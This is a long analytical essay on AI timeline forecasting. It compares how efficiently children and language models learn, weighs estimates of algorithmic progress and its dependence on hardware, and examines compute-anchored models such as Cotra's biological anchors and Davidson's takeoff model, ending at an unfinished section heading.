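Language models learn from far more words than children do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three. A model that trains on a trillion words gets roughly 30,000 times as much. Frank also found that children learn words faster as they hear more, but language models don't, even when they train on speech addressed to children. This suggests that the difference lies partly in how children learn and not only in the quality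 of what they hear.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measures the grammar of Pythia-160m, a small model trained on about 230 billion words. The model scored 74% on a test where guessing would score about 50%. A child has met about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model was trained on about 2,300 times as many. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is only illustrative, because children also see, touch and get answers from the people around them. Pythia's designers also weren't trying to make it learn from few words, so a different small model might need far less text.

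Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews recent research and concludes that language models are also mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising on reasoning tasks.

#### Whether AGI needs to close it

These measurements don't establish that transformative AI needs to learn as efficiently as a person. A company cares how quickly its new manager learns the job, not how many words the manager read before starting. Frank's comparison and the grammar scores concern learning from scratch, which a model does once, before its developers make any number of copies.

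Defending the argument therefore requires evidence about how much practice a trained model needs at an unfamiliar job. Lappin's conclusion is closer to such evidence than the vocabulary figures are, but solving reasoning problems is still very different from running a company.

Copies could also share what they learn. If a thousand of them each spent a year at similar companies, together they would gain a thousand years of experience. That helps less where situations are rare or mistakes do serious harm, as in leading an army. The premise seems reasonable for such jobs but doubtful for designing chips, where a computer can test many of the designs. Kokotajlo notes that good enough research tools could be transformative on their own, even if no AI could do everything a person does.

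#### What compute can do about it

The best recent evidence on closing the gap comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025). In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they point out that the compute developers use for initial training grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%. They limited their models to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked how well a model could do with unlimited compute.

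Training a model on the same text again helps for a while. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text and that the benefit then falls quickly. When Kim and colleagues repeated the text too many times, their models began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. Making the models bigger eventually had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

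They fixed this with a much stronger dose of weight decay, a standard technique that keeps the numbers inside a network small and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about thirty times the usual one. Bigger models then did better every time, following the formula:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters should get a loss of about 3.47, and one ten times larger about 3.43. Adding more parameters after that would barely lower the loss, which can't fall below 3.43 however large N is.

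Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models got past this limit. With enough models of 300 million parameters each, the estimated loss fell to 3.34, and to 3.27 after the researchers adjusted the training settings for averaging. They estimated that the standard method, even with unlimited compute, would need 5.17 times as much text to match all their techniques together. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaging with 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with 73 billion, an improvement the researchers put at 17.5 times.

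Both sides of the argument can find support here. Each method had a limit that no amount of compute could overcome, and getting past it took a different method, as someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck would expect. But the ideas were simple and well known. Researchers had mostly studied how to make the best use of scarce compute, assuming unlimited text, so decades of failure are weaker evidence than they sound. The improvements also needed spare compute, because averaging requires training the same kind of model many times.

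These gains also did not require a search like evolution's. Kim and colleagues used compute to tune their settings until no single change produced a better model. Their results came from small models and small amounts of text, so their prediction that the gains will persist with more is an extrapolation. EfficientZero, a model published in the same year as Kokotajlo's essay, is an earlier counterexample. It learned Atari games to about human level from roughly two hours of play.

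The premise about bigger networks is better supported. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a model about two and a half times the size of Pythia-160m scored 81% on grammar after the same training, compared with 74% for Pythia-160m, so size helps. But making up a factor of thousands through size would take an enormous increase, and the formula from Kim and colleagues suggests that the gains from size alone reach a limit.

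Kim and colleagues estimated a gain of 5.17, and the remaining distance is easier to judge in steps of that size. The table shows how many such gains would close each gap, and how long each gain would have to take for the gap to close in thirty years.

| Comparison | Gap | Gains of 5.17 times needed | Years per gain for a thirty-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's grammar and a 13-year-old's reading and listening | 2,300 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
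| A trillion words and a three-year-old's experience | about 30,000 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Flapping Airplanes' estimate, low end | 100,000 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Flapping Airplanes' estimate, high end | 1,000,000 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

The estimates in the last two rows may be generous, because they come from a start-up that is pitching investors on its plan to close the gap, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Later gains may also be harder to find than the first, or may not add together. Still, the wait would last thirty years only if progress were quite slow, with one improvement of this size every four to six years.

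More people now have a reason to look for the missing ideas. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026 to work on training AI with less data and compute, though it has no product yet and is partly working on getting more out of Nvidia's chips. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need a hundred times less data. Even with that reduction, a model like Pythia would still need about 23 times as many words as a child to learn the same grammar.

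## How fast software improves, and how far that depends on hardware

The calculations so far mostly assume that methods become about three times as efficient each year. That factor is probably the least certain part of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gathers published estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some of the measured gain may also come from bigger computers instead of better ideas, in which case software progress would slow if computers stopped getting bigger.

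### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance and compare the compute used by the first system to reach it with the compute later systems needed. If the first system used 1,000 units of compute and one built four years later used 10, methods improved by a factor of 100, or a factor of about 3.2 per year.

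Grace's 2013 survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* was an early attempt to measure how fast algorithms improve, mostly on tasks outside machine learning. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Christiano thought her results fitted a halving of the required compute every 13 to 36 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 a year.

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied the method to neural networks. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one only until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, or by half every 16 months.

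Researchers can't cheaply retrain every old language model, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameters are its real parameters multiplied by a factor that grows by the same percentage every year, and effective data is defined the same way. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up to the growth in effective compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which matches the familiar figure of roughly threefold growth a year. Even so, growth in physical compute improved language models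 more over the period than better methods did.

### Recent estimates

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This lets them compare models that never took the same test, through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

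Their main estimate was that software improves 6-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a figure close to the main estimate, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, or growing 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

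The highest of the prominent estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell by a factor of 60 a year under one way of averaging the results and 16 under another. The post's overall guess for the following year is a factor of 20.

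| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | training image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI essay, author's best guess | all training, including the later stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |
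| MIRI, 2025 | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how fast software improves depend heavily on the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had probably already found most of the simple ways to use less compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports later research in which the apparent speed of progress differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

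The studies also differ in whether they measure price or compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a broad exam between late 2022 and late 2024. That is a factor of nearly 17 a year, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, with hardware improvements removed, the compute needed to run a model with a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of only about 3.2 a year.

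MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures catching up. Once one company has trained a strong model, others can train smaller models on its output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which has to be trained first. The catch-up rate therefore measures how quickly other groups could copy an AGI. The date of the first AGI depends on progress at the frontier, which is harder to measure because nobody trained a giant model with old methods for comparison.

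Small datasets can produce absurd estimates of software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. MIRI's rates for separate capability levels range from 2 to about 30,000.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing them lowered the higher estimate from 57× to 44× per year and left the lower one at 16×. The commenter conceded the point but still thought such a wide spread showed that the method was unreliable. When asked for a forecast, the commenter expected the compute needed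 for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year, so the two sides disagreed more about the method than about the number.

The statistical studies have a different weakness. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. An analysis with updated data also widened the study's interval for software progress to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

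I would not read much into the difference between 3 and 6 given all this, but no serious estimate supports a standstill.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they should have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data may account for much of the gain. Developers now filter their text heavily and use other models to write some of it, and the standard estimates count these changes as software progress.

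The other possible explanation is that some improvements save a larger share of compute when a developer has more of it. Suppose an old method needs C FLOP to reach some performance and a new one needs C / f(C). If f(C) is always 3, the new method is three times as efficient for everybody. If f(C) grows with C, a laboratory that buys more chips will record rising efficiency even if nobody invents anything new.

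In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for roughly a decade. They removed improvements from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the older LSTM design, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

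They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and for a better level it needed 29 times less. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave these gains:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers: 352 times.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on: 3.7 times.
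- Everything else they included: 2.6 times.

The product is about 3,400, or 2.1 times a year, and the first two items make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Somebody who had only 10^16 FLOP throughout the period would have seen a gain of about 20 times, or roughly 1.3 times a year, which is slower than chips improved.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets in question, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Scale also can't explain why models improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute. The essay from Epoch AI attributes that improvement to data. But even if the multipliers are wrong, Gundlach and colleagues have found a real problem with yearly rates, which is that they depend on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models with one extra design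 change appears to gain 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but only a single twofold gain when measured against ordinary transformers.

### The chess comparison

Chess shows how the choice of reference point can reverse a conclusion. Christiano wanted to know how much of the improvement in computer chess came from hardware and how much from software, so he had Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, compared with Stockfish 8, a strong program from about twenty years later. He chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network to exclude compute used during development.

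A chess team with the modern program could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. A team with modern hardware and the old program could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute. Over twenty years, a 50-fold improvement works out to 1.2 times a year and a 1,000-fold improvement to 1.4 times a year, so hardware looks more important, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster.

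Christiano then asked what it would take to play chess at the 2015 level. By that measure software looks far more important, because adding compute to the old program barely gets it to that level. Each doubling of compute adds less to a chess program's rating than the previous one.

A commenter sketched why the answer changes. Suppose a program's rating is log(log(compute)) + t, where t is time, and compute grows as e^t. The rating is then log(t) + t, which rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and shrinks over time, while the 1 comes from software and stays constant. Hardware therefore matters more at first and software matters more later, even though compute keeps growing at the same exponential rate. This is only a toy model, but it fits the odd pair of results.

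Both answers are correct, but the 2015 version is more relevant to the lag, since nobody has yet built an AGI and we want to know what it would take to reach a new level of performance. It is also the version for which "50 times less compute" is least informative.

### Whether "2020 compute" means anything

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on biology-based AGI forecasts. She asked whether, with any reasonable advantage in compute, the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, or a scripted chatbot like the 1960s program Eliza could match GPT-3. If they can't, it's hard to express the newer method's advantage as an amount of compute.

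Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that every algorithm has a range in which more compute makes it better, and that returns fall steeply above it. A new algorithm may not do much better than an old one within the old one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of compute that would be wasted on the old one. Xu therefore gave hardware most of the credit for past progress, even though new algorithms had "unlocked" the hardware.

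Kosoy saw that this would make ideas a minor bottleneck, because researchers would always find a suitable algorithm soon after the compute for it arrived. She accepted that it could justify treating the brain's compute as an upper limit, since researchers would match the brain at about that level, or sooner if evolution hadn't found the best available algorithm. But she didn't see how it could justify Cotra's main thresholds, which estimate how much compute a brain-sized network would need with 2020 methods. Those methods might soon stop improving with scale, and their successors might need a completely different amount.

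Xu answered by treating the conversion as an exchange rate, in which a FLOP in some later year is worth N FLOP in 2020 and N grows along a fairly smooth curve. He admitted that the starting estimate could be wrong, just as an estimate of AGI's needs in "1950-watt-equivalent" could be. Kosoy asked again what the rate could mean if no realistic amount of compute would let 2020 methods match the later ones. Kokotajlo said that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy replied that she was asking what the quantity meant, not how large it was.

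Kosoy is right about the definition. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with limited text, averaging many models reached a lower loss than a single model of any size could, so no amount of extra compute spent on a bigger model would match the averaging.

Xu's exchange rate can still work in a weaker form. Economists compare prices across decades by linking each year to the next, even though some goods, such as smartphones, didn't exist in 1950. Researchers can do the same with algorithms by comparing each method with its predecessor at a level of performance both can reach, then multiplying the gains. The result measures how much methods have improved, but it doesn't show that a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have worked in 2020. That requirement is then a guess about how much more progress AGI needs, measured in units based on past progress, and the guess fails if the missing step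 is unlike the earlier ones.

### Whether hardware drives software

Hanson noticed that in many fields, software gains have been about as large as hardware gains. Ho and colleagues cite an example from Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who tested programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. The 2019 versions running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as versions from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware.

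Software and hardware have often improved at similar rates, which would be strange if programmers and chip designers worked independently. Hanson thinks the most likely explanation is that better hardware causes better software. Faster machines let researchers test more ideas and make some methods practical that used to be too slow. He predicted that when single processors stopped getting much faster and manufacturers put more of them side by side, algorithms that divide up their work would keep improving while others improved more slowly.

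The match between software and hardware progress may be less common than it looks, because people tend to study fields where progress has continued. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a broader survey of algorithms used on large problems. Almost half the algorithm families had barely improved in decades, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. All had access to the same improving hardware, so hardware alone can't produce better software. Some of the families that barely improved may already have been close to the best possible algorithm.

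#### Compute for experiments

Software progress depends more directly on hardware in AI, because researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but good at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, and a researcher limited to models of that size might have dropped the idea.

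In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so researchers couldn't simply work them out on small models and scale them up.

Forethought's report lists several ways around the bottleneck. Better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And they can concentrate on improvements that don't require large training runs, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. These suggestions are reasonable but fit some kinds of progress better than others. Small experiments predict large ones well when a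 method scales smoothly, but the most valuable ideas may be the ones whose advantage barely shows at small scale.

#### Could software advance alone?

Economists and AI researchers have tried to answer this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software means more researchers, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

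Forethought's best guess from past data is that r is between 1 and 4. Hardware was growing when those data were collected, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. At an r of 0.5, each software doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 70% as long.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses more recent figures. It pools four estimates of efficiency growth, which come to about 2.5 times a year, and compares this with staff growth at leading laboratories, about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92 / 0.86, gives an r of about 1.07, almost exactly at the dividing line. But this assumes that all the progress came from the staff. If half of it came from more compute, r would be little more than 0.5.

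*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, capability stops growing when compute does, however good the algorithms become. The paper also points out that researchers with a fixed budget might start looking for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

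Freezing compute at today's level would also be much less restrictive than freezing it at 10^16 FLOP. A laboratory with a large cluster that discovered a successor to the transformer would get the full benefit immediately, but it would lose the automatic gain from running existing methods at ever larger scale.

### What this means for the lag

If hardware drives software progress, the claim that software is a separate problem lasting decades is much weaker, at least while hardware keeps growing. A hardware stall would then slow software as well. If software can advance without new hardware, a stall matters less, and the length of the lag depends mainly on how quickly researchers work.

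The table applies the different rates to Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. It starts from Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and counts the lag from the beginning of 2022, around when training runs passed the brain-lifetime threshold. The third column assumes that physical compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 each year, and the last column assumes that no training run is ever larger than Grok 4's.

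| Software gain per year | Grok 4's run in 2020 FLOP | Lag if compute keeps growing | Lag if compute stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 × 10^27 | 14 years | 67 years |
| 1.7 | 7 × 10^27 | 12 years | 32 years |
| 3 | 10^29 | 9 years | 15 years |
| 6 | 4 × 10^30 | 6 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^31 | 5 years | 6 years |

A lag of more than thirty years appears only if compute stops growing and software improves by less than a factor of two a year. If most software gains depend on scale, we should expect that combination after a stall, since software improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year at a fixed small scale (close to the rate Cotra assumed for software in general). If software can instead advance alone at the estimated factor of 6 a year, we should expect AGI within a decade of the threshold even if nobody builds another large cluster.

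The assumed rate of software improvement also affects what we can learn from existing models. If software improves threefold a year, Grok 4's training run fell well short of Cotra's short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP. If it improves tenfold a year, the run amounted to five times the requirement, so 10^31 FLOP was not enough.

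## How compute-anchored models produce a date

To turn a compute threshold into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast developers are approaching it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, traces this method to Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg. They took the brain's computing speed as the threshold, and around 2000 Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. In 2020 Cotra used the compute needed for training instead. She didn't know how much that was, so she spread her probability over a wide range of amounts.

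### Cotra's calculation

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and how much the biggest spender could afford for one training run in each later year. She set the probability of transformative AI by a given year equal to the probability that this spender could afford the required compute by then.

Her forecast of affordable compute rests on these assumptions:

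- A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and twice as much every 2.5 years after that.
- The largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025. The cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US output, after which it grows with the economy.
- Better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years.

Ahuja and Schmidt count six biological frameworks for estimating the compute requirement in Cotra's report. She weighted each by how plausible she found it. The last column below shows when the trends above would reach each median if methods halve the requirement every three years. It leaves out Cotra's ceilings on the total improvement in prices and methods, which would make the latest dates even later.

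| Threshold | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Median affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain lifetime, Cotra's second adjustment | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2042 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2046 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2061 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2074 |
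| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – |

A rough calculation for 2052 shows how the parts fit together:

1. If the US economy grows 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2052 is about $540 billion.
2. A dollar buys about 7 × 10^20 FLOP by then, so the largest run uses about 4 × 10^32 FLOP.
3. Methods are about 1,600 times as efficient as in 2020, so the run is worth about 6 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods.

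Cotra gives roughly even odds that this much is enough. Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Other accounts put her median at 2050 or 2053.)

The chance rises slowly after 2052 because spending reaches its limit in about 2042. Until then, effective compute grows tenfold every 2.7 years. After that, each tenfold increase takes more than four years.

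*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the strange high and low thresholds at either end of the table roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the forecast. The rough calculation is consistent with this, since it reaches the medium horizon's median in 2046, six years before Cotra's overall median.

### Where a lag enters

Cotra's curve shows when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. She also uses it to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, without adding a delay, because she expects the factors it leaves out to roughly cancel. Developers who can afford the compute may still lack the right data or need several attempts. But they may also get there without training one enormous model, for example by combining many narrower systems.

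This is a reasonable default for someone with no strong view about software. Someone who believes in a thirty-year lag thinks the late errors are much larger than the early ones, so they have to change the model by hand.

Anyone who claims that capability will lag compute by thirty years should first decide when the lag starts. Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP, the brain-lifetime figure before Cotra's adjustments, in 2021 or 2022. A thirty-year lag from that point ends in 2051 or 2052, at about Cotra's median date, so someone who counts this way already agrees with her. Her model counts the difficulty of the software as extra compute, since the 6 × 10^35 FLOP in the rough calculation is about 600 billion times the unadjusted figure.

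If they count from the year her full requirement becomes affordable, certainty about the lag makes every date thirty years later and moves the median date to 2082. To get the same result by raising the requirement, they would have to multiply it by about ten million. The median requirement would then be 6 × 10^42 FLOP, sixty times the evolution threshold.

A reader may instead think that AGI depends on a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet. Cotra distinguishes steady improvement in methods from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. The halving every two to three years represents only steady improvement, so a missing breakthrough fits most naturally in the 10% she assigns to the possibility that no threshold is enough.

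The medians below come from joining her three published probabilities with straight lines, so they are approximate.

| What the reader changes | Median |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a thirty-year lag counted from the first run of 10^24 FLOP | about 2052 |
| A 20% chance of a thirty-year delay after the requirement becomes affordable | about 2065 |
| A 50% chance of that delay | about 2075 |
| Certainty of that delay | about 2082 |
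| A 30% chance that no threshold is enough, instead of 10% | about 2075 |
| A 50% chance that no threshold is enough | after 2100, if ever |

Cotra's model doesn't rule out any of these changes. Karnofsky expects less of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that it is useful, even though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard.

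### AI that speeds up its own development

Cotra's growth rates don't depend on how good AI gets. Davidson's 2023 model drops this simplification. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a feedback loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which brings in more investment, which pays for better AI. Better AI also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper. In the model, AI can automate research on algorithms too.

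The calculation starts from an estimate that, with 2022 methods, AI that can readily do every task would need 10^36 FLOP. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. On Davidson's central estimates, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10^32 FLOP, and AI that can do 1% needs 10^30.

Hardware and software then improve separately, each according to how much labour, money and compute goes into research on it. For software, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. New chip designs take a year to reach production, but new algorithms have no such delay. Once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks, or 20% of the tasks in AI research, investors recognise its potential and spending grows faster.

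These feedback loops greatly shorten the last stage. With the original settings, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year before AI contributes much. At that rate, the 4 orders of magnitude between automating 20% and 100% of tasks would take ten years. The summary of Davidson's Open Philanthropy report gives a median of three years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a median AGI date of 2043 for Davidson's model, ten years earlier than for Cotra's. The interactive version gives about 2040 with its standard settings. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a playground where anyone can enter their own parameters. One early user's settings produced a forecast of AI doing 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with a singularity in mid-2028.

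If the final requirement stays at 10^36 FLOP, widening the gap between partly useful AI and AGI makes AGI arrive earlier in the model. AI starts automating research with less compute, and therefore sooner, so it has more time to speed up progress. Someone who expects a long lag because the last tasks are very hard to automate has to raise the final requirement or assume that research is less productive.

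Davidson's model assumes that 2020 algorithms could reach AGI with enough compute. Kannegieter disagrees. He thinks AGI is a major breakthrough or two away. Adding extra orders of magnitude of compute to account for these breakthroughs would produce a later date, but the number added would be made up. The model's feedback loops also make it harder to estimate how long the breakthroughs would take, because it isn't clear how much automated researchers would help find them.

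### A requirement without biology

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett gives transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043, which puts his median very close to Davidson's. He also considers the availability of compute the most important factor in AI progress. He estimates the compute requirement with the "direct approach", which he developed with Tamay Besiroglu and which doesn't require knowing how a brain works.

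The method asks how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing people couldn't tell from a human's. If a model could write scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from real ones, it could presumably do much of the work that goes into them. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Part of a language model's loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, and no model can remove it. The rest measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing.
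2. Each token of the model's writing gives an ideal judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to that removable loss. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or 2.2 units, so the judge needs 2.2 / (removable loss) tokens.
3. Scaling laws predict how the removable loss falls with more compute. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla law, it falls by about 30% for every tenfold increase.

At 10^24 FLOP, the Chinchilla law gives a reducible loss of about 0.22, so an ideal judge would recognise the model's writing after ten tokens. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens the judge needs takes about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. To fool the judge for 10,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper, a model would need about 3 × 10^43 FLOP, more than evolution used.

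People are much worse than an ideal judge at telling a model's text from a human's. If they need fifty times as many tokens, the compute requirement falls to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, between Cotra's estimates for short and medium horizons. A guess about how closely people read therefore changes the estimate by 11 orders of magnitude. Requiring the model to fool people for 100,000 tokens would raise the compute requirement by another 6.5 orders of magnitude.

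The direct approach still has an advantage over the biological thresholds because its scaling law rests on measurements of actual language models, and researchers can test it against later ones. The result is best read as an upper limit on the compute needed, because an AI could do excellent research without writing like a person. But the calculation includes no delay between having enough compute and training the model. Someone who expects a long lag would have to argue that scaling will stop working, or that being able to imitate a researcher's papers isn't enough to do the research.

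### How growth compared with the forecasts

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very good. A $1 billion run in 2025, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5 × 10^26. She was a little lucky, because individual runs seem to have cost less than she expected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, for example, cost about $400 million.

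Methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. If they halve the compute requirement every three years, they improve about 3-fold between 2020 and 2025. At the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI uses, they improved 243-fold. At that rate, Grok 4's training run was worth almost a hundred times as much effective compute as Cotra's assumptions imply for 2025, and better methods account for nearly all of the difference.

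*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reaches a similar conclusion from a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but expected methods to improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. He writes that they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but that it grew by 10.7.

The 3.6 is probably a slip. In the same comparison, 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute, which multiplied by 3.0 for methods gives the 10.7. Crox's own article says that Davidson's model originally had effective compute growing about 2.5 times a year. Its settings bear this out:

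- The share of world output spent on chips grows by a factor of 1.19 a year, the share of chips used for training by 1.55, and world output by 1.03. Multiplied together, these give 1.9.
- Research input for software grows by a factor of at least 1.18, which with returns of 1.25 gives 1.18^1.25, or 1.23.
- The product is about 2.3. Population growth and slowly improving chips account for the rest.

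Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also give about 2.4, so the forecasters were too low by a factor of more than four a year, not three. A thirty-year lag requires a gap of 12 orders of magnitude if growth is 2.5 times a year, but 17 if it is 3.6 times. A long lag was therefore much easier to believe in at the growth rates people expected in 2020 than at the actual rates.

#### Whether faster growth alone gives 2030

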